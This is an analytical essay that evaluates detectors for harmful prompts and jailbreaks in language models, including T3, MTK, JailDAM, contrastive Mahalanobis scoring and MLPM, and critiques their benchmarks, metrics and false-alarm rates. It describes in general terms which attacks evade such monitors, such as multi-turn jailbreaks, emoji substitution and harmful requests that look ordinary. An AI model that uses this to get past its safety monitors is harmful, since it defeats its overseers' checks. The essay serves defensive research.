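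The comparison with other safety tools is closer than the paper's summary suggests. Ganguly and colleagues give 75.2% on OffensEval and 61.7% on Davidson as the best competing FPR@95 values. Both belong to DuoGuard, a guard model (a model trained on labelled examples to classify text as safe or unsafe). But their table has lower values of 51.7% and 10.7% for Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service. On Civil Comments, Perspective's value of 14.1% was slightly better than T3's. On HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct, BeaverTails and XSTest, at least one guard model or moderation service had a higher AUROC than either version of T3.

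Some guard models have an FPR@95 of exactly 100%, mostly because of the format of their answers. A model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gives few distinct scores, so the only threshold near the 95% mark may be one that puts all texts in the same class. When Ganguly and colleagues instead used the probabilities behind Llama Guard 3's answers, its FPR@95 on OffensEval fell from 100% to 70%.

T3's performance also depends on its encoders. With an eight-billion-parameter encoder, the SVM version's AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.994 to 0.901, and its FPR@95 rose from 2.0% to 39.8%. T3 still outperformed the older scores in this test, but the paper does not explain why its results were so much worse with a larger encoder.

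### Which error the percentages count

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, but their tables appear to report a different quantity. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and every FPR@95 value listed for it corresponds to a whole number of them. For example, the 15.8% is 82 prompts. In a smaller test, the value is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but not a whole number of the 250 safe ones.

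The values are therefore probably miss rates, measured as is common in OOD research, with the threshold set to let 95% of safe prompts pass. If so, T3 misses 2.0% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval while flagging 5% of safe texts, and the SVM version misses 45.4% of the prompts in JailbreakBench at the same false-alarm rate. This interpretation changes neither the ranking of the detectors nor their AUROC, but someone who reads 2.0% as a false-alarm rate would expect less than half the false alarms the detector produces.

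### Instructions compared with tweets

In most of these tests, the harmful texts come from a benchmark and the safe ones from instruction datasets such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. On OffensEval, the detector must separate offensive tweets from harmless instructions. Tweets contain hashtags, user names and slang that instructions mostly lack, so a detector that responded only to these would also get a high AUROC. We therefore can't determine from an AUROC of 0.994 how much of the score is due to offensiveness.

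Emojis could contribute to the same problem. Tweets probably contain many more of them than instructions do, but Ganguly and colleagues give no emoji counts for any of their sources, so it's impossible to tell whether emojis helped T3 recognise the offensive tweets. A simple check would be to count the emojis in each source, then score the same tweets again with the emojis removed. A better check would include inoffensive tweets, which OffensEval and Davidson both contain, among the safe examples.

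The multilingual results have a similar gap. The SVM version's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one benchmark, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm looks alike in every language. They describe the reference texts as English, and if the safe test texts were English too, a detector that only recognized non-English text would do well on 13 of the 14 languages. The equally high value for English shows that language is not the whole explanation, but a difference in style between the harmful and safe texts could explain the English result.

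In one experiment, embeddings easily separated harmless texts by subject. With mathematical problems as the reference set and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as the anomalies, nearly all the detectors did extremely well, including some that failed on harmful prompts.

The test with 46 harmful prompts is more interesting because the prompts look harmless. Each is a harmful request rephrased as a student's question. T3, fitted on 1,250 Dolly prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.98, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that it can detect attacks designed to resemble safe questions. But the safe prompts were ordinary Dolly prompts and included no harmless student questions. If Dolly contains few questions framed this way, T3 may have responded to the framing, and it would also flag a real chemistry student's questions. The sample is also small. With 2 misses in 46, the true miss rate could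 plausibly be from about 1% to 15%.

T3 failed when the safe and harmful texts came from the same conversations. In hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic, people compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one. Ganguly and colleagues used the chosen responses as the reference set and the rejected ones as the anomalies. The two had cosine similarities above 0.95, and every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They reasonably blame the reference data, since the chosen responses also contain a lot of toxic text. The rejected responses also need not be harmful, since each is only the less preferred of two. The test shows that T3 cannot find small differences between near-identical texts, but it is weaker evidence of whether T3 can detect harm.

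The same dataset, hh-rlhf, may have affected the main results. The paper's main text lists three sources of safe texts, but its appendix lists hh-rlhf as a fourth, contributing an equal share. If the appendix is right, about 10,000 of the 40,000 "safe" texts come from a collection that Ganguly and colleagues themselves describe as containing extensive toxic content.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on WildGuardMix, a labelled set of prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or was adversarial, so flagging a harmless request in adversarial wording counted as a correct detection. T3's best AUROC on the human-labelled part was 0.888, but the safe texts came from other sources.

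The best-controlled result in the paper uses harmless and toxic prompts from the same benchmark, OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are ones that sound alarming. The team fitted T3 on 3,500 of the harmless prompts, then tested it on another 1,500 and on 600 toxic prompts. The AUROC was 0.911 for the mixture and 0.934 for the SVM, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. This is good evidence that embeddings can carry information about harm beyond genre. It does not show that the general-purpose version of T3 avoids false alarms on harmless prompts that sound alarming, because the version tested here was fitted on thousands of them.

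### When harmful prompts look more normal than safe ones

Many of the AUROCs for the older scores are below 0.5, including the 0.272 for Mahalanobis distance on AdvBench. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank safe prompts as more anomalous than harmful ones. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this, because the detector will still generally flag a larger share of the safe prompts than of the harmful ones.

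The score still contains information when its ranking is inverted, and reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.728 on AdvBench. But the reversed detector would flag the most ordinary prompts, and its AUROC on OffensEval would drop from 0.726 to 0.274. The developer would also need labelled harmful prompts to know to reverse the score, so the detector would no longer be one-class.

The inversion probably occurs because the harmful requests are short, conventional instructions, while the safe collections include long passages, code, lists and odd creative tasks. That would place the harmful requests closer to the average embedding than many safe prompts. The results on OR-Bench fit this explanation. When the reference set consisted of harmless prompts similar to the harmful ones, a plain Gaussian mixture on the embeddings had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.274 on AdvBench.

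Some of the low values may result from how the methods were adapted. Ganguly and colleagues also tested nine methods that they adapted from earlier work, most of them designed for image classifiers. Several of these need a classifier's outputs, which a text encoder doesn't have, so the team trained a small classifier on safe texts and synthetic background data to supply them. This substitute classifier could well explain why one adapted method, AdaScale, had an AUROC of 0.106 on Davidson, far below chance. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance don't need a substitute classifier, so their values below 0.5 are harder to dismiss. Those values occur only on the harmful requests, not on any of the six sets of toxic posts and text.

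The choice of reference set may also affect how well detectors find toxic text. The AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance comes from an illustration where, according to Ganguly and colleagues' conference poster, all the safe texts came from Alpaca. With a mixed reference set, Mahalanobis distance did much worse on all six toxicity benchmarks. The benchmarks also used different toxic texts from the illustration, so the reference set may not explain the whole gap.

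T3 reached 0.968 on AdvBench, while nearest-neighbour distance, a closely related score, reached 0.425. Possible reasons for the gap are that T3 uses three encoders, can flag texts in unusually dense regions, and compares the harmful prompts with one another.

### A score that depends on the other prompts

Recall and coverage use the ball around the new text, and the size of that ball depends on the other new texts. In the earlier example, the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If a harmful text is at 9 and the other new texts are ordinary ones at 0.5, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.5, the nearest of them is 5.5 away, which sets the ball's radius. The ball contains the reference text at 4, so recall is 1/5 and coverage is 1, both normal values. If a second harmful text is added at 9.2, the radius shrinks to 0.2, recall and coverage fall to zero, and the first harmful text looks anomalous.

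This follows from a general rule that Ganguly and colleagues prove by symmetry. If the new texts and the reference texts come from the same distribution, the expected recall is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of new texts in the batch. A reference text and the $n-1$ other new texts are then equally likely to be the closest to the text being scored, the second closest and so on. The chance that the reference text is among the $k$ closest is therefore $k/n$.

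The argument does not depend on the position of the text being scored, so it also holds for a harmful text as long as the rest of the batch is ordinary. The same reasoning applies to coverage. The two measures therefore give no information about whether a single prompt in an otherwise ordinary batch is harmful.

Recall and coverage become informative when many similar harmful texts arrive together. AdvBench consists of hundreds of requests with similar wording, so each has close neighbours in the batch and therefore a small ball. This could explain much of T3's success on AdvBench, although nobody has tested it. In *Forte*, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make the method compare two samples. They argue that this is usually not a problem in production because real inputs are also a mixture of normal and abnormal ones. But a mixture with one harmful prompt in a thousand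 is very different from a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of them.

An experiment in *Trust The Typical* shows how much T3 relies on these two measures. Ganguly and colleagues ran it with different subsets of the measures on four benchmarks of toxic and harmful text:

| Measures | AUROC | Reported FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.997–1.000 | 0.1–1.6% |
| Recall and coverage only | 0.985–0.999 | 0.1–3.9% |
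| Precision and density only | 0.949–0.967 | 20.8–34.9% |

The last row applies to screening one prompt at a time. A single new text has no other new texts to set the radius of its ball, so only precision and density can be computed. The AUROC is still excellent, but if the percentages are miss rates, the detector misses about a fifth to a third of the harmful texts while flagging 5% of the safe ones. The experiment did not include AdvBench, JailbreakBench or XSTest, where a detector without the batch measures would probably do worse.

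An operator could score each prompt together with a stored set of safe prompts. This would give the ball a radius, so recall and coverage would be defined, but by the symmetry argument they would be useless. The operator could instead wait for a batch of real prompts, but the normal value of recall depends on the size of the batch. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into a program that runs language models, fitted it on 1,000 safe texts and had it check 32 responses at a time. With $k=5$, the expected recall of an ordinary text would be 5/500, or 1%, during fitting and 5/32, or about 16%, in use. Unless the program corrects for this, ordinary responses would have abnormal recall values. Ganguly and colleagues found that T3 slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%, but they did not report how accurate the checks were.

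The batch measures may still help find campaigns, in which someone sends many variants of the same attack within a short time, but that is a different task from deciding whether to answer a single message.

### Following a prompt through the layers

A detector can avoid this dependence by comparing each prompt only with stored examples. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, do this with the internal states of the chat model itself. Their detector, MTK, rests on the idea that a jailbreak resembles a harmful request in some layers and an ordinary prompt in others. It works as follows:

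1. Store the last-token vectors of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts at every layer.
2. At each layer, sort all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
3. Find the ten nearest benign prompts and average their positions in the sorted list.
4. Put the averages from all layers in a row, which gives the prompt's trajectory.
5. Score the trajectory with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data at random and treats points as anomalous if a few splits are enough to isolate them.

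If the ten nearest stored prompts at some layer are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are malicious and the next ten are benign, the average position of the benign prompts is 25.5. Using positions instead of distances makes layers with very different scales comparable.

Zhang and colleagues fit the isolation forest on benign trajectories only, and MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks. But MTK is not strictly a one-class detector, because the positions depend on 800 malicious prompts. AdvBench supplied 100 of these prompts, as well as the harmful requests behind all the test jailbreaks. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the results. In a separate test on Llama 2, replacing AdvBench with another source of malicious prompts raised the AUROC with two of three benign sources and lowered it with the third.

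Zhang and colleagues' main test covered ten kinds of jailbreak on four open models from 2023 and 2024, with 500 jailbreaks and 500 benign prompts for each kind. The benign prompts came from both OR-Bench and ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users. None of the stored examples came from ToxicChat, so the test is harder and more realistic than one that uses only held-out texts from the same collections as the stored examples.

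| Chat model | MTK, average AUROC | MTK, lowest and highest | Best competitor, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.940 | 0.922–0.961 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.944 | 0.891–0.981 | 0.837 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953 | 0.918–0.990 | 0.848 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.923 | 0.835–0.957 | 0.895 |

MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. It was also more consistent than most of its competitors, which did well on some attacks and worse than chance on others. The MTK and T3 papers have no set of jailbreaks in common, so these figures are not enough to tell whether MTK is better than T3. Neither paper includes a test with emojis.

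MTK also produced few false alarms on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. With the threshold set to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, it flagged 2% of the OR-Bench prompts and caught 95% of the jailbreaks from one common attack. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge each prompt, caught 99% but flagged 55% of the OR-Bench prompts. MTK's 2% is less impressive because a quarter of its benign examples came from OR-Bench, and because Zhang and colleagues used only OR-Bench prompts that the chat model had not refused, which excludes the most confusing ones. Giving the competing detectors OR-Bench prompts as well reduced their false alarms but usually lowered their detection rates. SaP then flagged only 1% of the OR-Bench prompts, but its detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

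### One harmful prompt in a thousand

Harmful prompts are common in most tests like these. Half of the prompts in MTK's test were jailbreaks. Harmful prompts are presumably much rarer in everyday use, so a larger share of the prompts a detector flags there would be harmless.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that a detector catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, 1,000 are harmful, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 19,980. The share of flags that are correct is

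$$\frac{950}{950+19{,}980}\approx 4.5\%$$

About 21 of every 22 flagged prompts are harmless. Few published detectors do much better than a 95% detection rate with a 2% false-alarm rate, so weak ranking does not explain this. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

If T3's 2.0% on OffensEval is a miss rate, the detector would catch 980 harmful texts and flag 5% of the harmless ones, or 49,950, so only 1.9% of its flags would be correct. With precision and density alone, it would catch roughly 650 to 790 harmful texts for the same number of false alarms, and 1.3% to 1.6% of its flags would be correct.

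Zhang and colleagues report how many jailbreaks from one common attack MTK catches at different false-alarm rates, which makes it possible to see the trade-off:

| False-alarm rate | Jailbreaks caught | Correct flags if 1 prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 16% |
| 1% | 74% | 6.9% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 93% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.9% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Zhang and colleagues report that 94% of flags were correct, a share that high because half of their test prompts were jailbreaks. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, 1.8% of flags would be correct. The top row, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, is the least certain. If the test used 500 benign prompts, as in the main comparison, that rate would amount to half a prompt. Zero false alarms in 500 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and at that rate only about 3% of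 flags would be correct.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If 1 in 100 prompts were harmful, the detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would be right in about 32% of its flags. The effect of a low share also depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Blocking them all would reject about 20,000 harmless requests in a million. The same detector would be quite useful as a first filter, passing about 2% of the traffic to a slower and more careful check. At the 1 in 1,000 rate, harmful prompts would be about 45 times as common in that flagged traffic as in the full stream. Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a method that reasons about intent for prompts near the boundary.

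An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of messages. Suppose 5% of harmless prompts contain an emoji and the detector flags 20% of these. Emoji messages alone would then produce about 10,000 false alarms per million prompts, which is ten times the number of harmful prompts and half of the false alarms that a 2% rate allows. If the detector flagged about 1% of the other harmless prompts, the overall rate would still be 2%, and the published tables would not show the difference between the two groups.

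## Can the detectors tell harmful text from unfamiliar text?

A detector that flags a harmless message because of an unusual emoji is reacting to unfamiliarity rather than harm. Many tests cannot reveal this mistake because their harmless texts resemble the reference set. The clearest demonstration comes from research on vision-language models, chat models that accept images as well as text.

### A test with one kind of harmless input

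Companies often have written rules about harmful content but no comprehensive collection of jailbreaks. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, designed a detector for this situation. It needs only the rules and a set of harmless inputs:

1. GPT-4o turns the rules into a list of unsafe concepts, 40 for each category of harm.
2. The image-and-text encoder CLIP embeds the concepts and the input.
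3. The program calculates how similar the input is to each concept, which gives a list of numbers.
4. An autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs tries to rebuild that list. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

Although the concepts describe harm, the score measures how unusual an input's similarities to them are. A harmless input can therefore score high if its similarities form a pattern absent from the training inputs.

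Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on three collections of jailbreaks. The harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images, which also supplied the training data. JailDAM's overall AUROC was 0.955, higher than that of every detector they compared it with.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, showed how easy this test was. They fitted a plain Mahalanobis detector to the internal states of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, using 414 MM-Vet inputs and no harmful examples. Under the same protocol, it reached an AUROC of 0.994. They then ran JailDAM against one of the jailbreak collections twice, the second time with harmless inputs from two new sources, medical images with questions and text-only instructions:

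| Harmless test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MM-Vet inputs | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| The same, plus medical images and text-only instructions | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful inputs caught. Precision would have fallen somewhat even at a constant false alarm rate, because more harmless inputs produce more false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the number of harmless inputs, so its fall is the better evidence. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for the held-out MM-Vet inputs, 0.158 for the jailbreaks and 0.166 for the medical images, so harmless questions about medical images looked slightly more anomalous on average than attacks.

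The first protocol could not reveal this because all of its harmless inputs, and none of its harmful ones, came from MM-Vet. A detector that recognised MM-Vet inputs perfectly but had no information about harm would have scored 1.0. With several harmless sources, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each source, weighted by size. If half of the harmless inputs came from a familiar source with an AUROC of 0.913 and half from one the detector could not distinguish from attacks (an AUROC of 0.5), the overall AUROC would be about 0.71.

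With embeddings from another encoder, the general-purpose image and text model FLAVA, a one-class Mahalanobis detector reached 0.977 under the easy protocol. But on a harder benchmark with more varied sources, the best classifiers Hua and colleagues trained on FLAVA embeddings reached only about 0.6, even though their training data included labelled harmful examples.

In the December 2025 preprint, Hua and colleagues concluded that detectors trained only on benign data confuse malicious intent with "mere novelty". The evidence is strong for JailDAM but weaker for one-class detectors in general, because they did not repeat the extended test with the plain Mahalanobis detector and because most of JailDAM's trouble came from the medical images. The text-only instructions had lower reconstruction errors. Still, an AUROC of 0.994 is far from typical. Chen and colleagues' one-class text detector,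 which used Mahalanobis distance on selected features of six language models' internal states, had AUROCs between 0.743 and 0.885.

### Measuring the distance to harmful examples too

Hua and colleagues' remedy is to give the detector harmful examples as well. They model each benign and each harmful collection as a separate Gaussian and calculate a contrastive score:

$$s_{\text{con}}(\mathbf{z})=\min_{b}D_b(\mathbf{z})-\min_{h}D_h(\mathbf{z})$$

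The first term is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest benign collection, and the second is the distance to the nearest harmful one. For example, a medical question that is 30 units from the nearest benign collection and 40 units from the nearest harmful one scores −10, so the detector lets it pass. A second version uses the distances to the 50th-nearest benign and harmful examples.

Both versions take the last-token vector from a middle layer of the vision-language model. They first reduce it from 4,096 numbers to 256 with a small neural network trained on the labelled examples to push benign and harmful inputs apart.

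The harder benchmark has 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful training inputs. The test inputs come from other collections, except for one jailbreak collection that is used in both training and testing but supplies a different type of attack for each. More than half of the test inputs are text only. These come from two collections that contain both harmless and harmful requests, so the detector cannot tell the two apart just by recognising the source. Hua and colleagues don't report the text-only results separately.

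| Detector | Embeddings | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, original | CLIP | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM, contrastive | CLIP | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour contrast | LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Mahalanobis contrast | LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Mahalanobis contrast | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The two JailDAM rows are the fairest test of the idea. The contrastive version adds a second autoencoder trained on harmful inputs and subtracts its reconstruction error from that of the first. AUROC rose by 0.126, a large gain. At the chosen thresholds, nearly all of the improvement came from catching more harmful inputs, while the share of benign inputs flagged hardly changed. A stricter threshold could reduce false alarms by giving up some of those additional detections.

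The Mahalanobis version's 0.986 is harder to attribute to the contrast, because this detector also uses different embeddings and the trained network, and the benchmark has no one-class Mahalanobis detector for comparison. Without the network, the AUROC was 0.950 on LLaVA. On InternVL3, a third model, it was 0.810, compared with 0.950 for the full method. Averaging over all tokens instead of taking the last one had an even larger effect, lowering the AUROC on LLaVA to 0.738.

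A false-alarm rate of 15% is also surprisingly high for a detector with an AUROC of 0.986. Hua and colleagues set the threshold on held-out data from the training collections, and the unfamiliar benign inputs probably scored higher than that data did. They suggest that an operator could calibrate the threshold to keep false alarms below 1%. As with a one-class detector, this would work only if the calibration data resembled what users send.

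### The likelihood ratio

The argument for contrastive scores rests on a result from statistics. The likelihood ratio compares how probable an embedding is among harmful texts with how probable it is among benign ones:

$$\Lambda(\mathbf{z})=\frac{p(\mathbf{z}\mid\text{harmful})}{p(\mathbf{z}\mid\text{benign})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful equal this ratio times the odds before anyone looks at the text. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio has to be about 1,000 for the text to have an even chance of being harmful.

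A one-class detector estimates only a text's density among benign texts, which is the denominator of the harmful-to-benign likelihood ratio. Suppose a message with rare emojis has a density of $10^{-9}$ among benign texts and $10^{-12}$ among harmful ones. The detector flags the message because its benign density is tiny. But the likelihood ratio is 0.001, which is strong evidence that the message is harmless.

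The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, for any fixed false-alarm rate, no test catches more harmful texts than one that flags those with the highest likelihood ratios. Hua and colleagues present their score as an approximation of this optimal test. If benign and harmful texts each follow a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\Lambda(\mathbf{z})=\tfrac12 D_b(\mathbf{z})^2-\tfrac12 D_h(\mathbf{z})^2+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_b|}{|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_h|}$$

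The last term is the same for every text. But the formula subtracts squared distances, while the contrastive score subtracts the distances themselves, so the two can rank texts differently. If two classes have the same covariance, a text 4 units from the benign mean and 2 from the harmful one has a contrastive score of 2 and a log-ratio of 6. A text at 23 and 21.5 units has a lower contrastive score, 1.5, but a higher log-ratio, about 33. Hua and colleagues' claim that their score is monotonically related to the log-likelihood ratio is therefore too strong.

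The difference may help with unfamiliar text. With equal covariances, the contrastive score cannot exceed the distance between the two means, however strange the text is. The log-ratio has no such limit, so it can be extreme for a text that resembles neither class, even though both Gaussians are mostly extrapolation there.

A more serious problem is that the lemma assumes a known distribution of harmful texts. The detector has only a sample of known attacks, and attackers have a strong incentive to write texts unlike those. The test is then optimal only for past attacks, which is the main reason to want a one-class detector.

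### Contrast in text alone

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. Its detector, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM, originally the Latent Prototype Moderator), averages the last-token vectors of safe prompts and of harmful prompts at each layer of a chat model, and stores the two averages as prototypes. For each layer, it converts the Mahalanobis distances to the two prototypes into a probability of harm, then combines the layers with learned weights.

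MLPM on the open model OLMo2-7B had an average F1 of 0.902 across eight public test sets. The best guard model, WildGuard, averaged 0.889, and the other four ranged from 0.731 to 0.856. Two of the eight sets contain only harmful prompts, so their F1 scores don't measure false alarms. On one large labelled set, about 1,000 training examples were enough for competitive results.

The XSTest result is the most relevant here because the benchmark contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. MLPM's F1 of 0.969 corresponds to about 12 mistakes on 446 prompts. One version of T3, a one-class detector, did little better than chance on XSTest. The two tests used different safe prompts and embeddings, so they don't isolate the effect of harmful examples, but MLPM's result shows that a chat model's internal states can be used to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with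 similar wording.

MLPM also handled most unfamiliar harmless text well. Across seven collections of ordinary prompts, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the OLMo2-7B version flagged an average of 0.8%. It did less well on ToxicChat's real user messages, with an F1 of 0.765, though WildGuard's was lower at 0.701.

Even with harmful examples to compare against, a contrastive detector can mistake a whole genre of harmless text for harmful text with some models. On a distilled version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, MLPM flagged 51% of the exam questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but no more than 5% of the prompts in any of the other six collections.

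Kadadekar tested whether harmful examples help detection under stricter conditions, by comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. Similarity to the average safe response had barely separated the two. When he scored responses along the direction from the average unsafe response to the average safe one, AUROC rose to between 0.588 and 0.738 on the same two human-labelled datasets. A classifier using only twelve surface features, such as length and punctuation, reached 0.561 and 0.640.

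The gain is real but much smaller than one would expect from Hua and colleagues' figures. Part of the reason may be that Kadadekar controlled for topic. Before he matched the prompts, a contrastive score based on the prompt alone predicted whether the response was safe with AUROCs of 0.679 to 0.831. A detector learns from harmful examples which topics and styles are common among harmful texts, as well as what makes them harmful, and both can raise its score on an uncontrolled test.

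### Attacks missing from the examples

The dependence on examples was clear when Hua and colleagues tested multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They report 11.2% accuracy without any examples of this type. Adding 5 to 10 examples greatly improved detection, and performance on the other test data stayed steady.

Hua and colleagues explain the quick recovery with a bound on the number of examples needed, which is small if attacks of one type vary in only a few directions. For two such directions and a moderate error, the bound is about 44 times an unknown constant. They infer from their results that the constant is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the bound is consistent with those results but did not predict them.

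Hua and colleagues attribute this failure to the attacks lying close to benign conversations, so a one-class detector, which measures only the distance to benign text, would probably miss them too. A one-class detector has an advantage over a contrastive one when a new attack is far from both ordinary text and the known attacks.

Someone still has to find the first 5 or 10 examples and label them. Unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute, for a reason that Kadadekar derives. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_u$ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe texts, and let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_m$ be the average of a mixture with an unsafe share $\pi_u$. Then

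$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_s-\boldsymbol{\mu}_m=\pi_u(\boldsymbol{\mu}_s-\boldsymbol{\mu}_u)$$

The mixture gives the right direction, but the signal shrinks in proportion to the share of unsafe responses. When that share was 5%, Kadadekar's AUROCs on the human-labelled datasets fell to between 0.481 and 0.533, because chance differences between the samples outweighed the signal. Using the same number of labelled unsafe responses instead (105 in one dataset and 634 in the other) gave AUROCs of 0.571 to 0.693. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the signal would be one-fiftieth as strong as at 5%.

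### Unfamiliar emojis and ordinary-looking harm

The two-dimensional reference set from earlier shows how the two approaches treat particular messages. It has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 along the vertical axis. Suppose the harmful examples have the same spread around a mean at (0, 1). The one-class detector flags texts more than 2.45 units from the benign mean, and the contrastive detector flags texts closer to the harmful mean than to the benign one.

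| Text | Position | Distance to benign | Distance to harmful | One-class detector | Contrastive detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request similar to known ones | (0, 0.8) | 4 | 1 | Correct alarm | Correct alarm |
| Harmless message with unfamiliar emojis | (0, −0.6) | 3 | 8 | False alarm | No alarm |
| New kind of attack | (0, −0.6) | 3 | 8 | Correct alarm | Missed |
| Harmful request that looks ordinary | (0, 0.2) | 1 | 4 | Missed | Missed |

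The harmless emoji message and the new attack are at the same position in the embedding space, so no score computed from these embeddings can separate them. Choosing between the detectors therefore means choosing which of two errors to accept. Harmless messages with unusual emojis are presumably far more common than new kinds of attack, so nearly all of the one-class detector's alarms there would be false.

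In realistic dimensions, the contrastive detector can be much more reliable on emojis than a one-class detector. In the ideal 1,024-dimensional case, an emoji displacement of 12.6 units makes a one-class detector flag 95% of ordinary texts. If the harmful mean is 5 units from the benign mean and the covariance is the same, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 5 among ordinary texts. An emoji displacement in a random direction typically changes that ratio by about 2, which raises a false-alarm rate of 5% to only about 6% on average.

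That calculation assumes that emojis are unrelated to whether an example is harmful or benign, but carelessly chosen data can easily violate this assumption. If hearts appear in 20% of the benign examples and 2% of the harmful ones, a heart divides the ideal likelihood ratio by ten, so a harmful message with a heart looks safer than the same message without it. If the harmful examples include a collection of emoji jailbreaks and the benign examples contain few emojis, the error goes the other way, and a contrastive detector could flag friendly messages more confidently than a one-class detector would.

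A one-class detector will miss a harmful request that lies among ordinary texts. A contrastive detector can catch it if harmful examples lie even closer. MLPM's result on XSTest suggests that they often do in a chat model's internal states. When an emoji replaces the harmful word, contrastive detection also requires the model to interpret the emoji correctly. Llama-3-8B missed the harmful intent of most such requests in Cui and colleagues' test, so these requests may often lie far from the harmful examples in its internal states.

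A system can use more than one score. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) calculates Mahalanobis distances to a safe and an unsafe class and treats an input as out-of-distribution if even the smaller distance is above a threshold. In the table, the emoji message and the new attack both have a smaller distance of 3, so they would count as unfamiliar but not as harmful. The system could then send them to a slower check instead of blocking them. The ordinary-looking harmful request, with a smaller distance of 1, would still pass.

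*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) likewise explores OOD detection as a way to make guard models more robust to failures missing from their training data. Existing guard models are hard to test for this because their developers trained them on vast safety datasets, so the study trains its own guard models on a restricted dataset. The same design could settle much of the dispute over one-class and contrastive detectors if the test also included harmless text from sources that neither detector was trained on.

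## Does a detector stay reliable when models, users and attackers change?

The tests described so far took place at a single point in time, but a deployed detector may run for months. During that time, the company may replace the embedding model, users may start writing differently, and attackers may switch to new prompts. Any of these changes can make the reference set or the threshold out of date.

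### A new model under an old detector

When a company updates a model, the same text gets a different embedding, which researchers call embedding drift. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this drift in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* to test a safety classifier that nobody retrains. They embedded 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a simple classifier. They added random noise to the test embeddings. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

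The noise level of 0.02 used by Sahoo and colleagues turns an embedding by about 31 degrees, not the 1 degree or so they describe. They treat 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, but their formula adds a separate random number with standard deviation 0.02 to each coordinate. In 896 dimensions, the total noise has a length of about $0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60$, while the embedding itself has a length of 1.

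The description of 1 degree does fit another kind of drift in the study, which moves every embedding by the same vector. Sahoo and colleagues report that the largest such shift also brought AUROC close to chance. This is hard to explain, because the shift changes all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their order almost unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that heavy random noise can ruin a classifier without making it much less confident, but it provides little evidence about typical updates.

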